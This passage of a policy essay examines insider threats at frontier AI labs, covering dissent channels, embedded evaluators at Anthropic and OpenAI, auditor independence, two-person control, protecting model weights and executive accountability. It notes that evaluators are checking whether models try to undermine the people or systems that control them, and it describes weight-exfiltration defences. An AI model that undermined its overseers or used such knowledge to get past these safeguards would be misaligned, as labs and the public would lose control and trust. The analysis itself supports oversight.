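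Aviation avoids some of this danger by sending reports to an outside body. American pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The regulator generally won't penalize pilots for accidental violations they report promptly. AI labs could jointly fund a similar body, though a report would be harder to keep anonymous when only five people know about the model it describes.

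### Can a lawful channel prevent leaks and sabotage?

A channel for dissent can keep the engineer from stealing or destroying the weights only if she trusts it enough to use it and then accepts the answer she gets.

The first part is plausible. In surveys of American employees, most people who take a complaint outside their company have already tried someone inside it, so they seem to prefer a less drastic course if they think it might work. A channel would also let others correct her before she does anything irreversible. For example, if she has misunderstood a test result, a colleague with the full data could explain it.

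It is less clear that she would accept a refusal. Franck and Szilard did, but people with strong moral convictions tend to care more about whether a decision is right than whether they had a fair hearing. A refusal might even make her more dangerous, since she could tell herself she had tried everything else.

Someone who leaks a document usually wants other people to know what it contains, and may be satisfied if a regulator reads it and acts. But someone who plans to destroy a model wants to stop it, and a channel that leads only to a sympathetic listener won't do that. The channel should lead to somebody who can at least delay the release while others check the person's evidence.

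Even a partly effective channel would be valuable. In the earlier example of 50 employees, halving each person's 2 percent chance of wrongly destroying the weights would cut the chance that at least one does it from about 64 percent to about 40 percent. The remaining risk would still be far too high to rely on the channel alone.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether independent channels reduce leaks or sabotage. The hotline studies measure lawsuits rather than leaks, and sabotage by employees is so rare that even a large study might not detect a change. Leaks are common enough to study. If companies introduced independent channels at different times, researchers could see whether leaks fell after each introduction. Until someone does this, a lab should think of a channel as a good way to learn that it is wrong, and one that might also prevent some leaks.

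### Evaluators inside the labs

If a lab's employees all agree, nobody will use a channel for dissent. Outsiders could challenge that agreement if they don't share it. But independent checking is rare in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone, and because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

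In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of the evaluation group METR access to its offices, equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto those conclusions, though it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

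METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could at least tell readers about the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

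A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic declined. In a letter of 4 December, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy instead, since Anthropic had said it was worried about public disclosure. Anthropic's response to this request seems a fair test of whether it is protecting trade secrets or avoiding scrutiny, though politicians may leak a confidential copy.

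OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November with four organizations that study how AI models behave. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the people or systems that control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in a large training run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

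Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

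Both labs choose their own evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. This fear is reasonable, but the facts a competitor would want may be the ones readers need to judge the risk.

### Who chooses the auditor?

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that letting companies choose their own auditors makes audits less reliable. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and, for some, assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment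 changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that independent selection alone would have been enough.

On 29 September the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump at the White House. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge could bring outside checking to companies that have had little of it. But if each company picks and pays its own auditor, the companies will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

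In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts lab staff. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside.

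Gyges is right that METR couldn't force Anthropic to do anything, but an evaluator can still be useful if it publishes findings that embarrass the company, and METR did reveal how much Anthropic had removed. The social ties are a weakness because friends of the staff may share their blind spots, yet few people outside these circles have the skills to do the work. A lab could add evaluators from aviation or banking, who know less about AI but wouldn't have to worry about disappointing friends at the lab.

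### Would an evaluator notice a drifting culture?

These programmes mostly examine models and the systems that monitor them. This helps catch dangerous models, but a lab could pass every test while its leaders slowly persuaded themselves that their promises no longer applied. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) accepts that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself.

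Under the current terms at OpenAI, evaluators would probably miss such a change. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. An employee who fears her managers is unlikely to speak on those terms. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

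METR's broader access at Anthropic gives it a better chance of noticing that nobody mentions a safety rule any more, or that everyone laughs at the one colleague who does. But outsiders who spend time with the staff may also start to think like them. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She said it fired her for refusing to soften a finding about the bank. A court dismissed her lawsuit, but an earlier review for the New York Fed had found that its staff deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up.

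Regulators have tried to examine culture directly. Since about 2011 the Dutch central bank has employed psychologists who interview bank staff, send out surveys and watch board meetings to see whether anyone challenges the chief executive. There is little independent evidence that this prevents scandals. An evaluator at an AI lab could do something similar, for example by interviewing people who have just resigned and counting how often managers grant exceptions to safety rules. A rising number of exceptions would be a useful warning, since that is roughly how NASA came to treat damaged O-rings as normal.

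### Friends, housing and the cost of leaving

Brennan's advice to have outside friends and keep work, housing and therapy separate also applies to people who work at AI labs. If the engineer's landlord, therapist and boss all belong to the same circle, a disagreement at work can also threaten her housing and therapy. Before she accepts a claim because everyone around her believes it, she should check the argument herself or ask someone she didn't meet through the group.

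This advice rests mainly on the experience of people in a few groups. Experiments on group polarization make it plausible, but no experiment has tested whether making outside friends improves lab employees' judgment. A lab can still help cheaply by not expecting people to work every weekend and by paying for therapists who don't report to it or treat many of its employees. It shouldn't track employees' friendships, because that would invade their privacy and give them a reason to hide things from the lab.

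Better evidence supports testing beliefs against results. In forecasting tournaments run by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, about an hour of training in probability and common errors made randomly chosen volunteers roughly 10 percent more accurate. The questions had clear answers, usually within a year. The engineer can't test whether AI will cause human extinction that way, but she can write down what she expects the next model to do in safety tests and what result would make her less worried. Her managers should do the same, and they should all compare their predictions with what happens.

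Members also need to be able to leave without serious hardship. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of troubled groups, told Brennan that people's experiences of the same group differed greatly depending on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Evidence from ordinary workplaces supports this. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that when American states raised unemployment benefits, employees filed more complaints about workplace safety, presumably because they were less afraid of losing their jobs.

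Lab employees earn far more than most people who depend on unemployment benefits, but some still have a lot to lose by resigning. A foreign engineer on a common American work visa usually has only 60 days to find another employer after her job ends. A lab could keep anyone who resigns over safety on the payroll for six months and promise in writing never to take back shares they have already earned. Some people would abuse this offer, and it would make leaving easier for the most worried employees. But that would do much less harm than an engineer staying because she feels trapped and deciding that she can only stop the model by destroying it.

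## Limiting what one person or a small group can do

If an engineer can't copy or destroy the model weights alone, it matters much less why she might want to. The same limit stops an idealist, a thief, or a spy who has stolen her password, and nobody has to work out which one they are dealing with.

In August 2014, somebody sabotaged a turbine at the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium, causing more than $100 million in damage. Investigators suspected an insider but never publicly established who did it or why. Screening staff for dangerous beliefs might not have helped, because the saboteur may not have had any. A rule against working alone near the turbine might have prevented the damage whatever the motive.

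### Two people, separate jobs and a record

The American armed forces use two-person control for nuclear weapons. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is with a weapon, and each must know enough about the work to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule protects against mistakes as well as malice, so it is easier to ask of people who have done nothing to deserve suspicion.

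Banks rely more on separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody controls all of it. For example, the employee who enters a large payment can't also approve it. Barings, a British bank, let Nick Leeson both trade in Singapore and run the office that recorded his trades, which allowed him to hide his losses. In 1994 an internal audit recommended splitting the two jobs, but the bank hadn't done so when it collapsed in February 1995 with losses of over £800 million. Many banks also make staff take two weeks' leave in a row, so that somebody else does their work and may notice anything odd.

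American laboratories that store the most dangerous microbes limit who may enter, record each visit and keep an inventory of samples. These records can't stop a theft by themselves, but they discourage people who expect to be caught and can clear the innocent afterwards, as long as the people they track can't alter them.

Narrow access means giving people only the access their work requires, which reduces the number who could make a terrible mistake. In the earlier example, each of 50 employees had a 2 percent chance of wrongly deciding to destroy the weights. The table shows the chance that enough of them make that decision to put the weights at risk.

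| People with access | One can act alone | Two must act together |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |

The figures for two people are too high in one respect, because the two would also have to find each other, and asking the wrong colleague would expose the plan. They are too low in another, because they were calculated as if people make mistakes independently, and friends who have spent months persuading each other don't. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her together. The second person should therefore come from a different team and preferably a different circle of friends.

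### Model weights and research secrets

The weights are worth protecting because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of building a model. The research organization RAND (2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

RAND recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access to them, and running a programme to detect and deter insider threats. It also recommends that staff use models through interfaces that make copying difficult. According to RAND, most uses of a model don't require unrestricted access to the full weights, so researchers could still do much of their work. The engineer could question the model, and even show that it is dangerous, without being able to take a copy.

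Because model weights are large, a lab can also slow theft by limiting how fast data can leave its servers. At one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives other people time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits and required two people to authorize access to the weights. Even so, Karnofsky's admission about skilled employees suggests that these measures can make theft much harder but not impossible.

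RAND's study is about theft. If an engineer instead wants to destroy a model, the simplest protection is a backup that other people control.

Research secrets are harder to protect, because people carry them in their heads, as Hall and Fuchs did. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, examine how a lab could protect the techniques that make its models better or cheaper to train. Their main principle is compartmentalization, which means dividing up information so that few people know all of it. They describe five levels of protection without saying which one a lab should choose:

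- Levels 1 and 2 consist mostly of good ordinary security and hardly disturb anyone's work.
- Level 3 adds formal rules about which information is sensitive, along with an insider-threat programme.
- Levels 4 and 5 can include isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focus on lost productivity when they discuss the drawbacks of the strictest levels, but these levels would also recreate some of the secrecy between colleagues that did harm in Aum and Leverage. A lab can reduce this danger by keeping its training methods secret while letting every team read its safety tests and the objections to them. The two kinds of information will sometimes overlap, since a test result may reveal how a model works.

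### What the Army missed about Bruce Ivins

Some people need access for their work, so organizations also try to judge who can be trusted with it. The American armed forces use personnel reliability programmes for nuclear work, which continue after hiring and draw on medical records, drug tests and reports from supervisors and colleagues. In the 1970s and 1980s, these programmes removed thousands of people a year from nuclear duties, often for drug or alcohol abuse. They therefore mostly identified people who were unreliable in ordinary ways, rather than people acting for a cause.

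The case of Bruce Ivins may be the best-known failure to judge an insider. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with the attacks, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then concentrated on Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department concluded that he had sent the letters alone, perhaps because he feared that the vaccine programme he had spent his career on was failing and thought an attack would revive it.

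With a court's permission, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists read Ivins's medical records and reported on them in 2011. He had stalked women and broken into sorority houses for years. In 2000 he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman. He had also written to a colleague that he had "paranoid, delusional thoughts". The panel concluded that the Army could have learned enough to deny him access if it had followed up the information available to it. Colleagues mostly saw a likeable eccentric who juggled and played the keyboard in church. The laboratory also let him work alone with anthrax at night, so no second person was there to make up for what the vetting had missed.

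His guilt remains disputed. In 2011 the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove that the spores came from his flask. Investigators searched his home and car and found no spores from the attacks, and some former colleagues doubt that he had the time and equipment to make the powder. The panel also knew whom the FBI had blamed, which makes warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. But whether or not he was guilty, a man who has described a plan to poison someone shouldn't work alone with anthrax.

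In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan use the Ivins case to show that organizations fail to act even on warning signs that seem obvious afterwards. People don't want to ruin a colleague's career, or they assume that somebody else has already reported him. Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on background checks, which cover only a person's past. Ilyass Boughalab passed one to work as a safety inspector at the Doel nuclear plant, and left in 2012 to fight with jihadists in Syria. Bunn and Sagan recommend combining several measures, taking employees' grievances seriously, and checking whether people follow the security rules.

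Their evidence consists of spectacular failures. These show that it is unwise to depend on a single check, but not how often reliability programmes have succeeded without attracting attention.

### Why screening for beliefs fails

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal or destroy a model if they could. The lab gives everyone a test that catches 90 percent of such people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average, the test will flag 4.5 of the five and about 250 of the other 4,995, so less than 2 percent of the roughly 254 people flagged will be real threats.

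For half its flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,100 innocent employees. No known test of radicalization comes close to that rate, or even to the 5 percent in the example. When the National Research Council examined lie detectors in 2003, it considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also have flagged nearly 1,600 loyal employees.

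A defender of screening could say that the first test only selects people for closer examination. That is reasonable when the second test is cheap and private, as in medicine. If the lab gave its 254 suspects a second test of the same quality, and the two tests' errors were independent, about 17 suspects would remain, four of them actually dangerous. Thirteen innocent people would still be under suspicion, and one of the five dangerous employees would probably have passed. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because an employee with unusual opinions will probably look suspicious on both tests.

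Screening employees for their beliefs would work especially badly at a frontier lab. If many researchers think there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everybody, a test for that belief would flag much of the research staff. Employees would soon learn which answers to give, and the most honest ones would get into trouble.

Automated monitoring doesn't solve this. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2026) considers using AI to watch for insider threats at nuclear sites. Such a system could work around the clock, apply the same criteria to everyone and notice patterns that people miss. But there are few real cases to learn from, and Baweja and colleagues also warn about privacy, fairness and misuse of the system. A lab can use such software more safely to detect unusual copying of data than to guess at anyone's state of mind.

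### Friends who know, and what to do when they call

People who plan violence often tell someone. Paul Gill and colleagues studied 119 lone attackers in the United States and Europe and found that nearly two-thirds had told friends or relatives what they intended. The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 American school attacks and found that in 81 percent of them, at least one other person, usually a friend, schoolmate or sibling, knew of the attacker's plan or idea.

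Employees who commit sabotage also seem to give some warning. The Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders. Most of the saboteurs had already worried people at work, and most acted after a setback such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager. The saboteurs usually wanted revenge, however, so an engineer who hopes to save humanity might behave differently.

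Most people who say something alarming never act on it, so even a friend's report will often be a false alarm. But a report like "she asked me to help her delete the backups" is much better evidence than an opinion about extinction, because it describes an act.

Michael Williams, John Horgan and William Evans found that friends were often the people best placed to notice that someone was considering violence, but were reluctant to report it because they feared the consequences. If the engineer's closest colleague thinks a call will get her fired or arrested, he will probably wait until he is certain, which may be too late. He is more likely to call if the person who answers can start by offering help.

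In counter-terrorism, this help often takes the form of case management. A case worker finds out what someone needs, arranges support such as mentoring, housing or mental health care, and checks on their progress. Britain's Channel programme works roughly like this. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (Lewis, Marsden and colleagues, 2024) is a review that found no rigorous studies of whether case management reduces radicalization, but did find 47 studies of how such programmes run. Skilled staff whom clients trusted made the work easier, while too much emphasis on risk was an obstacle in 17 studies. It remains unclear whether participation should be compulsory or voluntary.

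Research on other kinds of violence helps only a little. Lewis and colleagues found mixed results for mentoring and for an intensive form of family therapy. Zych and Nasaescu also looked for evaluations of programmes that work with the families of radicalized people, but none met their standards.

Nobody knows whether early help prevents attacks, so a lab shouldn't present it as a proven remedy. But a mistake usually does less harm with early help than with screening. If the engineer's friend has misunderstood her, she loses an hour to an awkward conversation, whereas an investigation could get her fired. This advantage disappears if the helper secretly works for the security department or if accepting help goes on her record.

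Help may not be enough if she has started to plan something. The lab could then suspend her access to the weights for a few weeks, with full pay, while someone with authority over the release examines her evidence. Nuclear programmes also suspend people temporarily, for example while they take medication that could affect their judgment. A suspension does little harm if she is innocent, and her managers don't have to decide whether she is a fanatic.

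### When security teams watch critics

AI companies face real threats. On 15 April 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man entered Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing an executive's name and told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed", according to The Wall Street Journal. The encounter ended without violence.

In September, Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He cited a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats, including terrorism, crime and activism. Another Anthropic advertisement, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, similarly lists activism next to insider risk. A security manager at the company had also said on a podcast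 that an outside firm, Samdesk, warned Anthropic that a protest would start early, which let the company take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

Anthropic didn't respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. Ulaş (2026), in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* ("A Controversial Move by the AI Giant"), writes that the company rejects the allegations, but quotes no denial. In July, before the article appeared, Anthropic told *The Wall Street Journal* that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early.

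Boguslaw calls the system "pre-crime", a phrase more alarming than the known facts. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) points out that there is no evidence that Anthropic investigated individual protesters at that event or used its own AI model, Claude, to watch them. Finding out when a protest starts is also ordinary work for a bodyguard. But the advertisements name activism itself as a threat, although most activism is lawful. Listing trespass, stalking and threats of violence instead would have covered the real dangers without grouping peaceful critics with terrorists.

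One report to the police shows how hard individual cases are to judge. Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had told Claude he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". The user later told *The San Francisco Standard* that he had been joking. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that police neither arrested nor charged him, and that Anthropic didn't give them the chats. Reporting an apparent death threat seems reasonable. Withholding the chats was harder to defend, because it left the police unable to judge the threat for themselves. The law professor Eric Goldman said that companies face liability if they stay silent and a crime follows, so as they become more hated they will feel pressure to report people who pose no danger.

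The police have similar incentives. WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from federal agencies and from fusion centers, where American police forces and agencies share intelligence. One report, from a New York bureau, predicts that AI could cause large protests that "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". The Intercept (2026) published a bulletin from a Philadelphia fusion center that treats opposition to data centers as a possible first step towards violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could not independently verify the document, which seems to date from December 2025.

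Seven in ten Americans don't want a data center near their homes, according to a Gallup poll that The Intercept cites. That is well over 150 million adults, so opposition to data centers gives police almost no help in finding the few people who might attack one.

Monitoring people for their opinions can also do harm. Jon Penney found that visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, even though reading about terrorism is legal. Employees who expect their managers to treat doubts as a security problem may likewise keep quiet, and the lab would lose the warnings it most needs. Surveillance may also confirm a hostile person's sense of being treated unfairly, a feeling that Bélanger and colleagues linked to radical intentions.

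Monitoring at work can even encourage ordinary rule-breaking. In experiments by Chase Thiel and colleagues, people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat, apparently because they felt less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker when they thought they were being treated fairly. A lab still has to record who accesses the weights, but staff will accept this more easily if the record covers only the weights and includes everyone who accesses them, even the chief executive.

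### Rules that bind executives

Two-person control of American nuclear weapons protects the country from a rogue missile officer, but not from the president, who has the most power to do harm and can order a nuclear strike alone. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

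Labs could easily make the same mistake. If an executive can order two subordinates to copy the weights, or can remove the rule that requires two people, two-person control doesn't usefully constrain that executive. Bankman-Fried could have a colleague rewrite FTX's safeguards, so he didn't need to evade them.

A board can restrain a chief executive if it can dismiss him, but this power is weak when staff and investors want him back. OpenAI's directors dismissed theirs in 2023, and he returned within five days. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its nonprofit's board could halt the release of a model. This is stronger than a promise the company made only to itself, because state officials can object if OpenAI abandons it. Anthropic created a trust with the power to elect most of the company's directors. The trust's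 members own no shares in Anthropic, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Neither arrangement is publicly known to have faced a test as hard as the 2023 dismissal.

The company can also split authority internally. The person who judges whether a model is safe enough to release could report to the board, and only the board could dismiss her or set her pay. Steps that are hard to undo, such as releasing the weights or removing a safeguard, should need two people who don't depend on each other for their jobs. Bankman-Fried had a point that somebody has to make the final decision on most business, and a lab under attack can't wait for a committee to meet, but that is a weak reason to let one person take such steps alone.

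Giving every safety officer a permanent veto would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic officer would then decide for everybody. Letting officers delay a release for two weeks while the board examines the evidence would avoid this, though the lab might lose its lead over a competitor as a result.

Executives also need to face penalties when they break the rules. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of the British bank Barclays, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticizing a colleague he had hired. Regulators fined him about £640,000 in 2018 for how he had handled the letter. He kept his job, but a junior employee who had tried to unmask a whistleblower might have been fired.

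Finally, leaders aren't bound by a rule they can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient. A lab could require the board's approval and 90 days' public notice before it weakens a safety commitment, with an exception for emergencies that an outside body confirms. Under such a rule, Anthropic's leaders might still have dropped the promise to pause, perhaps for good reasons, but employees, customers and regulators would have had 90 days to object before the change took effect.
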